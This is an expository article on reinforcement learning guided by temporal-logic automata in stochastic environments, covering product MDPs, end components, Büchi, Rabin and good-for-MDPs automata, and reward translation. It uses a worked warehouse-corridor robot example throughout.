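# Reinforcement learning guided by automaton specifications in stochastic environments

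## What does it mean to guide a learning agent with an automaton?

Specification-guided reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a person describes a task in a formal logic and an agent learns, by trial and error, to complete it with the highest possible probability. An automaton, a machine with finitely many states, connects the description to the learning by following the agent's run and recording how much of the task is complete. The field combines two older ones: reinforcement learning, which supplies the trial and error, and formal verification, which checks programs against precise requirements and supplies the logics and automata. Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known of these logics, linear temporal logic, in 1977.

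Suppose a warehouse robot has to collect a parcel and then deliver it, without touching a wet patch of floor. Its environment is a corridor of four cells.

| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivery point | empty (start) | pick-up point | wet floor |

The robot can drive left or right, one cell at a time, and stays put if it drives into an end wall. Every move works as intended except driving right from cell 2, which takes the robot to cell 3 with probability 0.9 and makes it slide past into cell 4 with probability 0.1.

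### States, actions and rewards

The usual model for such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and, for each state and action, a probability for every next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. In the corridor, the states are the four cells.

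A policy is a rule that chooses an action, or a distribution over actions, based on the history so far. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic policy chooses a single action at each step instead of a distribution. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP determines a probability distribution over runs.

In reinforcement learning the agent knows the states and the actions but not the transition probabilities. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form of access to the system as a simulator with two functions. One resets the system to a starting state, and the other takes an action and returns a randomly drawn next state. The simulator can be the physical robot. If the robot drives right from cell 2 a thousand times and ends up on the wet floor in about a hundred of them, it has a fair estimate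 of that transition's probability, which is 0.1.

Traditionally, a reward function r(s, a) specifies the agent's task by assigning a number to each state and action. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γ^t r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Discounting keeps the sum finite over an endless run and makes early rewards worth more than late ones.

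Someone has to choose these rewards, which both define what the agent should accomplish and guide it while it learns, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out. It is easy to choose them badly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving task in which a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above a car that stays parked.

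Agents can also collect a reward without doing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards included in a benchmark for humanoid robots. Nine of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both of them authors, but the reward's flaws also showed in two hand-scripted policies that scored about as well, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place.

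### Why the current state is not enough

The parcel task has a further problem that no choice of reward values can fix. From cell 2, the robot should drive right if it doesn't have the parcel and left if it does. A reward of the form r(s, a) gives the same value for driving right from cell 2 in both situations, because the cell is the same. Jothimurugan and colleagues make this argument about the simple task of going to a place and coming back.

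*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point on a larger map, a 12-by-9 office grid in which an agent must visit the coffee machine and then the office. In the paper's sample run, the agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine, steps right to return to (4, 6), and then goes down twice to the office. The agent is at (4, 6) twice and has to act differently each time.

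A policy that sees only the cell suffers as well, and in the corridor one can work out by how much. If the robot always drives left from cell 2, it never gets the parcel. If it always drives right, it picks up the parcel, backs out, drives right again and keeps shuttling until it slides onto the wet floor. Both policies succeed with probability 0. A coin helps. Suppose the robot drives right from cell 2 with probability x, left otherwise, and makes the sensible move everywhere else. Its chance of success is then

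0.9 (1 − x) / (1 − 0.9x),

which is about 0.82 for x = 1/2. As x shrinks towards 0 the chance creeps up towards 0.9, but the robot dithers at the delivery end for longer and longer, and at x = 0 exactly the chance drops to nothing. A robot that remembers one bit, whether it has the parcel, gets the full 0.9 and needs three moves.

### Labels, traces and temporal logic

To describe the task without cell numbers, we first pick a few basic facts, here h (the robot is on the wet floor), p (it is at the pick-up point) and d (it is at the delivery point). The label of a state is the set of basic facts true in it, so cell 3 has the label {p} and cell 2 has the empty label {}. A trace is the sequence of labels along a run. For example, the run through cells 2, 3, 2, 1 has the trace {}, {p}, {}, {d}.

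Most of the theory assumes that the labels are computed without error. A simulator can do this by checking coordinates, but a real robot has to use sensors, and Parac and colleagues built their method because sensor readings are sometimes wrong.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite traces. It takes the basic facts, joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time:

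- X a ("next"): a holds at the next step.
- F a ("eventually"): a holds now or at some later step.
- G a ("always"): a holds now and at every later step.
- a U b ("until"): b holds now or at some later step, and a holds at every step before that one.

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the others. F b is shorthand for "true U b", and G a for "not F not a".

The parcel task becomes

(not h) U (p and ((not h) U d)).

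Read from the outside in, the formula means that the robot stays off the wet floor until it reaches the pick-up point, and from that step on stays off the wet floor until it reaches the delivery point. Formulas of this shape are common in practice. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate among coloured zones, includes "(not g) U ((b or m) and ((not g) U y))", which means that the robot must reach the blue or the magenta zone, then the yellow one, and avoid green throughout.

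Small differences in the formula change the task. In *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) an office robot has to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without breaking any decorations, and the formula is

F(coffee and X F office) and G(not decoration).

The last part forbids decorations for ever, even after the coffee has arrived, whereas the parcel formula drops its ban on the wet floor once the delivery is made. The parcel ban doesn't cover the delivery step itself, because "until" constrains only the steps before the final one, so delivering to a wet cell would count as a success. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) closes this gap by requiring "office and not decoration" at the moment of delivery. Its version of the coffee task is the best-known relative of the parcel robot task. The gap is harmless in the four-cell corridor, where no cell has two facts in its label,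 but it shows that a precise formula can still differ from what its writer meant.

### The automaton

A formula over whole traces is awkward to use in the middle of a run, but an automaton makes it usable step by step. For the parcel task, the automaton needs four states: waiting, carrying, done and failed.

The automaton starts in waiting. It stays there on the empty label {} and on {d}, because passing the delivery point without a parcel doesn't affect the task. It moves to carrying on {p} and to failed on {h}. From carrying, it moves to done on {d} and to failed on {h}, and stays in carrying on {} and {p}. It never leaves done or failed.

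This is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which means it has finitely many states, and each state and label together determine exactly one next state. Its accepting state is done. Parac and colleagues sort traces into goal traces, dead-end traces and incomplete traces, which here correspond to done, to failed, and to waiting or carrying. Toro Icarte and colleagues attach rewards to the transitions of such an automaton and call the result a reward machine.

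### The product of robot and automaton

The robot's cell and the automaton's state together determine the right action, but neither does alone. The product MDP is the MDP whose states are these pairs. In *LANTERN* (2026), the probability of going from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a equals the environment's probability of going from s to s′ under a, provided that the automaton moves from q to q′ on the label of s′. Otherwise it is 0. The automaton's transitions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the environment.

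For the corridor, this gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. Four can never occur, such as cell 3 with waiting, because arriving at cell 3 changes waiting to carrying. The outcome is already settled in eight others, which leaves four pairs where the robot still has a decision to make.

| Cell and automaton state | Drive left | Drive right |
|---|---|---|
| 1, waiting | 1, waiting | 2, waiting |
| 2, waiting | 1, waiting | 3, carrying (0.9) or 4, failed (0.1) |
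| 3, carrying | 2, carrying | 4, failed |
| 2, carrying | 1, done | 3, carrying (0.9) or 4, failed (0.1) |

The construction works because cell 2 now appears twice, once paired with waiting and once with carrying. A successful run starts in (2, waiting), moves right to (3, carrying), left to (2, carrying) and left again to (1, done). A failed run can pass through the same first three states, but then the robot moves right, slides and ends in (4, failed). The trace of the failed run is {}, {p}, {}, {h}, and its first three labels match those of the successful run.

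Papers differ on when the automaton reads a label. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) defines a product in which the automaton reads the label of the state the agent enters, as above, so the label of the starting cell goes unread unless it is fed in separately. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) uses the label of the state the agent leaves. The automaton then lags one step behind, and the successful run passes through (3, waiting) and (1, carrying) before it counts as done. The choice makes no substantive difference, but mixing the two conventions in one program can easily cause a bug.

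The product can get large, since it has a state for every pair of environment state and automaton state. But a learning agent doesn't have to build it all in advance. Hau and Abate compute each pair only when the agent or its planner reaches it. They also end a simulated run with value 0 as soon as the automaton reaches a state from which it can never accept, because the task can no longer succeed.

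A dead end is a state from which no continuation can meet the specification. The automaton detects only the dead ends that follow from the labels. If a door locked behind the robot and cut it off from the parcel, the automaton would stay in its current state, and only the environment's transitions would show that the robot could no longer complete the task.

### Satisfaction probability

Expected reward is replaced by the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under a given policy meets the specification. Guo and colleagues write it as Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)], where π is the policy, φ is the formula, τ is a random run under π, and the indicator 1(τ ⊨ φ) equals 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. A run that nearly satisfies the formula therefore still counts as 0, and a run that satisfies it quickly counts the same as one that takes longer.

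In the product, this probability is the probability of ever reaching done. Xuan and Wang give the argument for the two-automaton version of the construction. Because the automaton is deterministic, each run of the robot corresponds to exactly one run of the product. Corresponding runs are equally likely because the product copies its transition probabilities from the environment. A run satisfies the formula exactly when its counterpart reaches an accepting state. The construction therefore turns a question about histories into one about reaching a set of states, for which standard algorithms exist.

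In the corridor, the robot can finish from (2, carrying) by driving left, so the best achievable probability there is 1. From (3, carrying), it can drive left to (2, carrying), so the best achievable probability is also 1. From (2, waiting), it has to risk the slide at some point, so the best achievable probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The best policy in the product is memoryless, meaning it depends only on the current pair. In the real corridor, the same policy needs a small, fixed amount of memory. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) gives the amount as one mode per automaton state. The parcel robot therefore has four modes, but only waiting and carrying ever affect what it does.

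### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

The parcel task is settled after finitely many steps. Its formula is co-safe, which means that every trace that satisfies it has a finite beginning that guarantees satisfaction, whatever comes afterwards. *Transfer Entropy in MDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) restates a quick test, by which a formula is co-safe if "not" appears only in front of basic facts and the only temporal operators are "eventually", "next" and "until". The parcel formula passes this test, but the coffee formula with "always not decoration" doesn't. The coffee formula is indeed not co-safe, because a robot that has delivered the coffee can still break a vase later.

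One way around this is to use finite traces. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) has much the same operators, but "always" means "until the end of the trace". Every LTLf formula, including the coffee formula, translates into a DFA, as *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes for LTLf in general. The traces can have any finite length. A fixed deadline, such as "deliver within 50 steps", is a stronger restriction, and Jothimurugan and colleagues treat it separately because it allows much stronger guarantees.

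Other tasks never end. For example, "visit A again and again" is written G F a, which means that at every step, the agent is either at A or will visit it later. No finite part of a run can show that the agent satisfies this task, because an agent that has visited A a million times may still stop visiting it.

Such tasks call for a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. Two states suffice for G F a. The automaton moves to the accepting state whenever the label contains a and to the other state whenever it doesn't, so it keeps returning to the accepting state if a keeps occurring. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-state example for a robot that must keep visiting two offices. The automaton moves through a cycle as the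 robot visits them and returns to its accepting state only after the robot has visited both.

The word "some" in the definition matters because a Büchi automaton may have several possible moves on the same label. Certain formulas require this nondeterminism. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy "eventually always a", meaning that a holds from some point onwards. Nondeterministic choices are hard to combine with random outcomes, so much of the literature uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, whose moves are deterministic once they enter the part that contains their accepting states.

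Small risks also matter far more in endless tasks. Suppose the robot has to shuttle parcels for ever and never touch the wet floor (G F p and G F d and G(not h)). Each round trip includes one drive from cell 2 to cell 3, which the robot completes safely with probability 0.9. Its chance of completing twenty trips safely is about 0.12, and its chance of completing all of them safely is 0. Every policy therefore has satisfaction probability 0, although the same robot completes a single delivery nine times out of ten. An endless task needs a region where the agent can keep going for ever without risk (a suitable end component), and this corridor has none that contains both the pick-up and the delivery point.

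### Planning, learning and proving

All the numbers so far depend on knowing that the robot slides with probability 0.1. With that knowledge, finding the best policy is a planning problem, which we can solve by building the product and computing the policy from it. If the probability is unknown, the robot has to learn. It can discover the risk only by driving right from cell 2 and sometimes sliding, and it receives no signal until it first happens to complete the whole task. A learned policy may work well in every test without any proven bound on how often it fails, or on how many trials it takes to get within a percentage point of the best possible 0.9. Whether such bounds exist depends on the kind of task and on what we can assume about the unknown probabilities.

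## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

If the parcel robot never slid, every action would have one certain outcome, the corridor would be an ordinary graph, and a plan would be a list of moves. The endless shuttle task, which no policy can satisfy in the slippery corridor, would be easy. The robot would start in cell 2, drive to 3, go back through 2 to 1, and repeat that loop forever. Planners for deterministic environments search for such loops.

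### Planning when outcomes are certain

Smith, Tůmová and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints*, plan for a robot that must satisfy an LTL formula and also return to some useful place as often as possible. Their model of the environment is a weighted transition system. It has finitely many states, a starting state, a set of allowed transitions, a label for each state and a positive weight w(q, q′) on each transition, which stands for travel time. The formula has the form "φ and G F π", where φ is any LTL formula and π is a basic fact such as "the robot is at an upload point". The cost of a run is

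C = lim sup [T(i + 1) − T(i)] as i → ∞,

where T(i) is the time of the i-th visit to π. The lim sup picks out the longest gap that keeps recurring, so a slow start costs nothing. If each move in the corridor takes one second and π is the delivery point, the shuttle loop costs 4.

The planner translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and forms its product with the transition system. The product has an edge from (q, s) to (q′, s′) if the robot can go from q to q′ and the automaton can move from s to s′ on the label of q. The edge keeps the weight w(q, q′). A run of the product satisfies the formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often. Since the graph is finite, such a run must visit at least one accepting state f infinitely often, so a plan needs only a path from the start to f and a cycle from f back to f.

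A run that never repeats itself can't do better than the best repeating run. Visits to f divide an optimal run into pieces. Among the kinds of piece that recur infinitely often, we choose the one that gets from f to its first visit to π soonest. In the original run, the pieces that followed it infinitely often took at least as long to reach π, so repeating the chosen piece never produces a longer gap between visits to π than the original run had.

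To find the best cycle, the planner uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to compute distances between the product states where π holds. It then uses a variant of the algorithm to find routes whose longest hop is as short as possible, and joins these routes to an accepting state. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the number of product states. Smith and colleagues tested the method on a miniature car in a taped-out road network, where the car had to keep gathering data at three parking spots and upload at one of two others after each gathering. The network had 26 states and the automaton 16, which gives 416 pairs. A laptop took about six seconds to find a plan with at most 3.6 minutes between uploads. Adding one restriction on where the car could upload increased the automaton to 29 states, the computing time to 22 seconds and the longest gap to 3.77 minutes.

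All of this relies on the car following the plan. Each manoeuvre in the road network led to exactly one next state, so the plan determined every future state.

### From plans to policies

Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, distinguish three cases. If each action has one outcome, graph search is enough. If an action has several outcomes of unknown probability, the planner has to solve a game against an opponent who picks the outcome. If the probabilities are known, the model is an MDP and the planner has to find a policy. (The same paper replaces the longest gap between visits with an average cost per cycle.)

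When outcomes are random, a list of moves no longer suffices. For example, consider a robot that has to pass five doors in a row, where each try opens a door with probability 0.8. If a try fails, the door stays shut and nothing else happens. The fixed plan "open, go through, open, go through" works only if every door opens at the first try, which has probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Planning two tries per door raises the probability of success to 0.96^5, or about 0.82, and three tries raise it to about 0.96. The policy "keep trying until the door opens, then go through" succeeds with probability 1, which no finite list can achieve, and needs 6.25 tries in total on average.

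The shortest path has a counterpart too. Let V(s) be the best probability of ever reaching a set of target states from s. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) write it in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, V(s) = 1 for target states, and for all others

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′. This is a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its successors. It contains no discount factor and no cost per step.

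Now add a dead end. Let each try open the door with probability 0.8, do nothing with probability 0.15 and jam the lock for good with probability 0.05. If V′ is the value on the far side of the door, the equation becomes

V = 0.8 V′ + 0.15 V + 0.05 × 0,

so V = (0.8 / 0.85) V′, or about 0.94 V′. Over five doors the best policy succeeds with probability 0.74. If every failed try jams the lock, retrying is useless and the best policy does no better than the fixed plan, at 0.33.

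Value iteration solves the equation numerically. It sets V to 1 on the targets and 0 elsewhere, then applies the right-hand side repeatedly. For the last of the doors that can jam, the estimates are 0.8, 0.92, 0.938 and 0.941, and they settle just above 0.941. After k rounds, the estimate is the highest possible probability of reaching a target within k steps.

Value iteration must start from 0 because the equation can have more than one solution. If the robot may also wait in front of the door, waiting adds the option V = V to the maximum. V = 1 then also solves the equation, although no policy succeeds with probability 1. The true value is the smallest solution, which value iteration approaches from below. Bounded value iteration adds an upper estimate to determine when to stop. It has to treat such loops separately, because otherwise the upper estimate would stay at 1.

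### From cycles to end components

In the slippery corridor, a graph search still finds the shuttle loop because every move in the loop is possible, but the robot is certain to slide off eventually.

When outcomes are random, an end component replaces the cycle. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, at least one permitted action. No outcome of a permitted action leads out of the set, and the permitted actions connect every state in the set to every other. The shuttle loop is not an end component because a slide can take the robot out of the set. If a slide left the robot in cell 2 instead, the same cells and actions would form an end component, and the robot could shuttle forever with probability 1.

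Most of the theory depends on two facts about end components, which *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) restates. First, once a run is inside an end component, some policy keeps it there forever and uses every permitted action infinitely often with probability 1. Second, under any policy, the run eventually stays in some end component with probability 1.

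In the product of an MDP with a deterministic Büchi automaton, let U be the union of all end components that contain an accepting state. The central theorem is that the highest probability of satisfying the specification equals the highest probability of reaching U.

One half of the proof builds a policy that reaches U with the highest probability and, when the agent enters an accepting end component, chooses among the permitted actions at random. From any state in the component, the agent then has probability at least ε of visiting an accepting state within n steps, where n is the number of states and ε > 0 is fixed. The probability that it visits no accepting state for kn steps is at most (1 − ε)^k, which goes to 0 as k grows. The same bound holds after every visit, so once inside the component, the agent visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

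The other half shows that no policy does better. Under any policy, if a run uses an action infinitely often in some state, then with probability 1 every possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often. So no outcome leads out of the set of state-action pairs that the run uses infinitely often, and the run keeps travelling between all the set's members, which makes the set an end component. A run that satisfies the formula visits an accepting state infinitely often, so its end component is accepting and the run has reached U. Therefore, the probability that a policy satisfies the formula is at most the probability that it reaches U.

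This reduces any LTL task to reaching a set of states. The planner builds the product, finds its end components by graph search, keeps the accepting ones and computes the highest probability of reaching them. Value iteration approximates that probability, and linear programming finds it exactly in time polynomial in the size of the product. In the parcel task, all accepting end components consist of pairs whose automaton state is done, so the theorem gives the same result as the earlier calculation.

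### Possible transitions and exact probabilities

Finding end components requires knowing which transitions have nonzero probability, but not their exact probabilities. The same is true of finding the larger set of states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the exact probabilities matter only for the chance of reaching this set.

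In the example with harmless failures, the robot succeeds with probability 1 whether a door opens with probability 0.8 or 0.01, though it needs 6.25 tries on average in the first case and 500 in the second. With jamming locks, the probability of success depends on the exact numbers. If a try opens the door with probability p and jams it with probability j, the robot gets through with probability p / (p + j). For j = 0.05, that is 0.94 when p = 0.8 and 0.17 when p = 0.01.

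Some errors in a model matter much more than others. If the planner knows which transitions are possible but has their probabilities slightly wrong, a small enough error changes the answer only slightly. Leaving out a rare transition can change it drastically. Suppose a robot must pass through a door infinitely often, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of permanently jamming the lock. The probability that the robot satisfies this specification is 0. In a model that omits the jam, that probability is 1.

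### Planning as if outcomes were certain

As a shortcut, a planner can keep the fast graph search by treating each random action's most likely outcome as certain, a step called determinisation, and replanning whenever something else happens. FF-Replan is the best-known planner of this type. *POrTAL* (2025) builds on it and describes both FF-Replan's success as a heuristic and its weaknesses.

The shortcut works perfectly for doors where failure is harmless. The agent plans as if its next try will succeed, and when it fails, the new plan is to try again.

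But if the robot can choose between the five doors that can jam and a longer corridor without doors, the planner prefers the doors, because in the determinised model every door opens at the first try. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.74, although the corridor offers 1. Replanning doesn't help, because no plan can succeed once a lock has jammed. *POrTAL* describes a milder failure, in which a robot looks for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The robot should check the table on the way, but with FF-Replan it generally goes to the desk first and has to turn back if the cup isn't there. This wastes time, but the robot can still complete the task.

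Another way to determinise an MDP is to turn every possible outcome into a separate action. The planner then takes rare outcomes into account but treats them as if it could choose them. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) gives the example of an action that puts a ball on a cube and occasionally drops it on the table. FF-Replan can use that action to put the ball on the table, although the attempt will usually fail. Keeping only the most likely outcome didn't solve the problem in the paper's experiments, because an action often had two or three outcomes of similar probability.

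The choice of outcomes can also help the planner. If the planner assumes that every attempt to open a door jams the lock, it correctly sends the robot down the longer corridor, but in a building where every route has doors it finds no plan at all. *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (2017) selects the determinisation to suit the problem and reports that its planner found successful policies very quickly, even in domains known for their dead ends. It also notes that, as with virtually all replanning methods, little can be guaranteed about the quality of the plans. This is a serious drawback when the satisfaction probability itself matters, because the determinised model contains no probabilities from which to compute it.

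### Why an automaton must not guess

The theorem above assumed a deterministic automaton. Smith and colleagues didn't need one because, when each action has only one possible outcome, a plan determines the whole trace. If the automaton has two possible moves, the search can pick the one that works out later. When outcomes are random, the move has to be chosen before the rest of the trace is known.

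Consider an agent that flips a fair coin in its first step. After heads, a holds for ever, and after tails, b holds for ever. The formula

(X G a) or (X G b)

is true on every run, so its satisfaction probability is 1. A natural Büchi automaton for it has two possible moves on the first label. One leads to a state that checks "always a" and the other to a state that checks "always b". In the product the policy has to choose between the moves, and it has to do so on the label of the starting state, before the coin lands. It is right half the time, so the product gives a satisfaction probability of 0.5.

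The automaton is a correct translation of the formula. For every trace that satisfies the formula, some run of the automaton accepts it, but which run accepts depends on the future. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example. Its automaton accepts every trace over the letters a and b, but must predict the next letter at each step. When a fair coin produces the letters, the true probability of acceptance is 1, but the product gives 0.

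The product can underestimate the satisfaction probability but never overestimate it, because every accepting run of the product produces a trace that satisfies the formula. Hahn and colleagues define an automaton as good for MDPs if the probability computed from the product equals the true satisfaction probability for every finite MDP. *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022) explains the idea as a game against nature, in which the automaton's choices must never prevent the player from reaching the best possible probability.

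Deterministic automata always pass this test because they leave no choice of transitions. Other automata can pass if they let the policy delay its choice. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small automaton that forces an early choice and fails. Adding a loop that lets it stay in its starting state makes it good for MDPs, but also changes the set of traces it accepts.

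### Rabin automata, LDBAs and good-for-MDPs automata

The traditional solution is a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. Such an automaton can express "eventually always a", which no deterministic Büchi automaton can. It needs only one state and one pair, where B contains the transitions on labels without a and G contains those on labels with a.

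Deterministic automata can be very large. *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) proves a bound on the automaton's size that is doubly exponential in the size of the formula, with up to 2^n pairs, where n is the number of basic facts and future operators in the formula. The older route first builds a nondeterministic Büchi automaton and then makes it deterministic. For a Büchi automaton with n states, *Buchi Determinization Made Tighter* (2014) gives a construction with fewer than about (1.65n)^n states and 2^⌈(n−1)/2⌉ pairs. The automaton's size matters because it multiplies the number of environment states. In *MoChiBA*, which presents an extension of the model checker PRISM, Sickert and Křetínský identify the size of the resulting product as the limiting factor in analyzing MDPs.

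A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) has two parts, and only the second must be deterministic. The second part contains all accepting transitions, and no transition leaves it. This condition alone doesn't make an automaton good for MDPs, since the automaton in the coin example is limit-deterministic and still gives 0.5. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues note in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic* that LDBAs in general can be used to decide only qualitative questions, such as whether the satisfaction probability is 0.

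Their own construction does give the right probabilities. The first part of the automaton is deterministic and tracks what remains of the formula. The policy may jump to the second part at any time, and each possible jump corresponds to a guess about which "always" subformulas hold from then on. The second part checks the guess. In the product, a jump is an extra action that changes only the automaton's state.

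In the coin example, the remainder after the first label is "(G a) or (G b)". If the coin lands heads, the next label is {a}, and the remainder becomes "G a". The policy waits for that label and then jumps with the guess that "G a" holds. The guess is always right, and the product gives the correct probability of 1.

The proof that waiting always suffices resembles the one for end components. Under a policy with finite memory, the run eventually enters a region that it never leaves and where every state keeps recurring. For a subformula "always ψ", if ψ has a positive chance of failing after a visit to some state in the region, then it fails with probability 1, because the run visits that state infinitely often. Otherwise, with probability 1, ψ never fails in the region. The truth of every "always" subformula is therefore settled inside the region, so a policy loses nothing by waiting until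 then to jump.

Sickert and colleagues compared the number of states with those from two programs that produce Rabin automata, ltl2dstar and Rabinizer. A few of their results:

| Formula | LDBA | Rabin (ltl2dstar) | Rabin (Rabinizer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If G F a₁ to G F a₄ all hold, so do G F b₁ to G F b₄ | 6 | 129 | 5 |
| (G F a₁ or F G b₁) and (G F a₂ or F G b₂) | 5 | 4,385 | 13 |
| The same with three such pairs | 9 | ran out of time or memory | 198 |
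| G F (F a or G X b or F G (a or X X b)) | 19 | 7 | 13 |

How much smaller the LDBAs are depends heavily on the formula and on the competing program. Over a collection of 359 formulas, the LDBAs had 9,518 states in total and Rabinizer's automata had 10,616, with two failures each. The advantage over Rabinizer, the better Rabin translator, was small on ordinary formulas and large on certain kinds.

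In the worst case, LDBAs are no better. Sickert and colleagues construct formulas of length proportional to n² for which every LDBA needs at least 2^(2^n) states, which is more than four billion at n = 5. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, derive translations into all the main types of automata from a single theorem. The resulting sizes are asymptotically optimal: doubly exponential for Rabin automata and LDBAs, and singly exponential for unrestricted Büchi automata. Schewe and Tang (2023), in *On the Succinctness of Good-for-MDPs Automata*, prove that good-for-MDPs automata can be exponentially larger than unrestricted ones that accept the same traces.

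For some common formulas, good-for-MDPs automata are nevertheless much smaller than deterministic ones. Weinhuber and colleagues consider G F (a and Xⁿ b), which means that infinitely often, a holds and b holds exactly n steps later. A deterministic automaton needs about 2^n states to track at which of the last n steps a was true. Their automaton needs n + 1. When a occurs, it may start counting, and after n steps it checks for b. It can also drop the count and start again at any time. A wrong choice does no permanent harm, and if the pattern keeps occurring, random choices detect it infinitely often with probability 1. For n = 10 their automaton has 11 states, while the standard tool Owl produces one with 1,024, even after a reduction step. Finding the smallest good-for-MDPs automaton for an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-hard, so for the general case they offer a polynomial-time method for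 shrinking automata that isn't guaranteed to reach the minimum size. On one family of message-protocol formulas, it shrank an automaton from 261 states to 21.

The choice of automaton also affects learning. A planner that knows the MDP can work backwards from the accepting end components to find the correct jump. A learner has to try the jumps, and an LDBA can have exponentially many, none of which can be undone. Hahn and colleagues therefore propose "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs without being limit-deterministic and never offer more than two moves on the same label. Slim automata and LDBAs both use the Büchi condition, which only requires the agent to keep visiting good states or transitions. A Rabin condition also requires the agent to eventually stop visiting bad ones, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives this as the reason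 Rabin automata are difficult, if not impossible, to translate into a reward.

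## Can the specification be turned into a reward without changing which policy is best?

The product MDP has states, actions and transition probabilities but no rewards, and most learning algorithms need rewards. Q-learning, the best-known example, estimates the discounted reward that will follow each action in each state, and updates its estimates after each step. It is model-free, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. To use such an algorithm for a specification, a designer has to attach rewards to the product so that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The obvious choice is a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts and 0 otherwise.

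### How discounting changes the ranking

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes. The short route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, and the long route takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, their expected rewards are

- short route: 0.9 × 0.99^5 ≈ 0.856
- long route: 1 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.818

A robot that maximises this reward perfectly takes the short route and fails one time in ten, even though the longer route always succeeds. The longer route earns more only if γ^15 exceeds 0.9, which requires γ to be above about 0.993. If the short route succeeded with probability 0.99, γ would have to exceed 0.9993. So the right discount factor depends on probabilities that the robot has yet to learn.

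Without discounting (γ = 1), the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability, at least for tasks that end. But the Bellman equation can then have several solutions, as it did for the robot that may wait in front of a door. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning can get stuck in a wrong solution. For example, if all its estimates start at 1, it may never lower them.

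Endless tasks have a worse problem if the agent earns 1 at every accepting transition. The total reward then measures how often the agent accepts, while the specification only requires it to keep accepting for ever. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to accept every ten steps with one that either accepts at every step or never accepts, each with probability 0.5. The first satisfies the specification with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but with γ = 0.99 the second has the higher expected discounted reward, 50 to about 10.5. Raising γ doesn't help, because the ratio moves closer to 5 to 1.

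### Rewards taken from the acceptance condition

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues proposed the first model-free scheme for this problem in 2014. They translated the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and built one reward function for each of its pairs (B, G). The agent receives a penalty R₋ for a transition in B, a reward R₊ for a transition in G and 0 otherwise. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair every reward-maximising policy does too, provided that the discount factor γ is close enough to 1 and R₋ is large enough compared with R₊.

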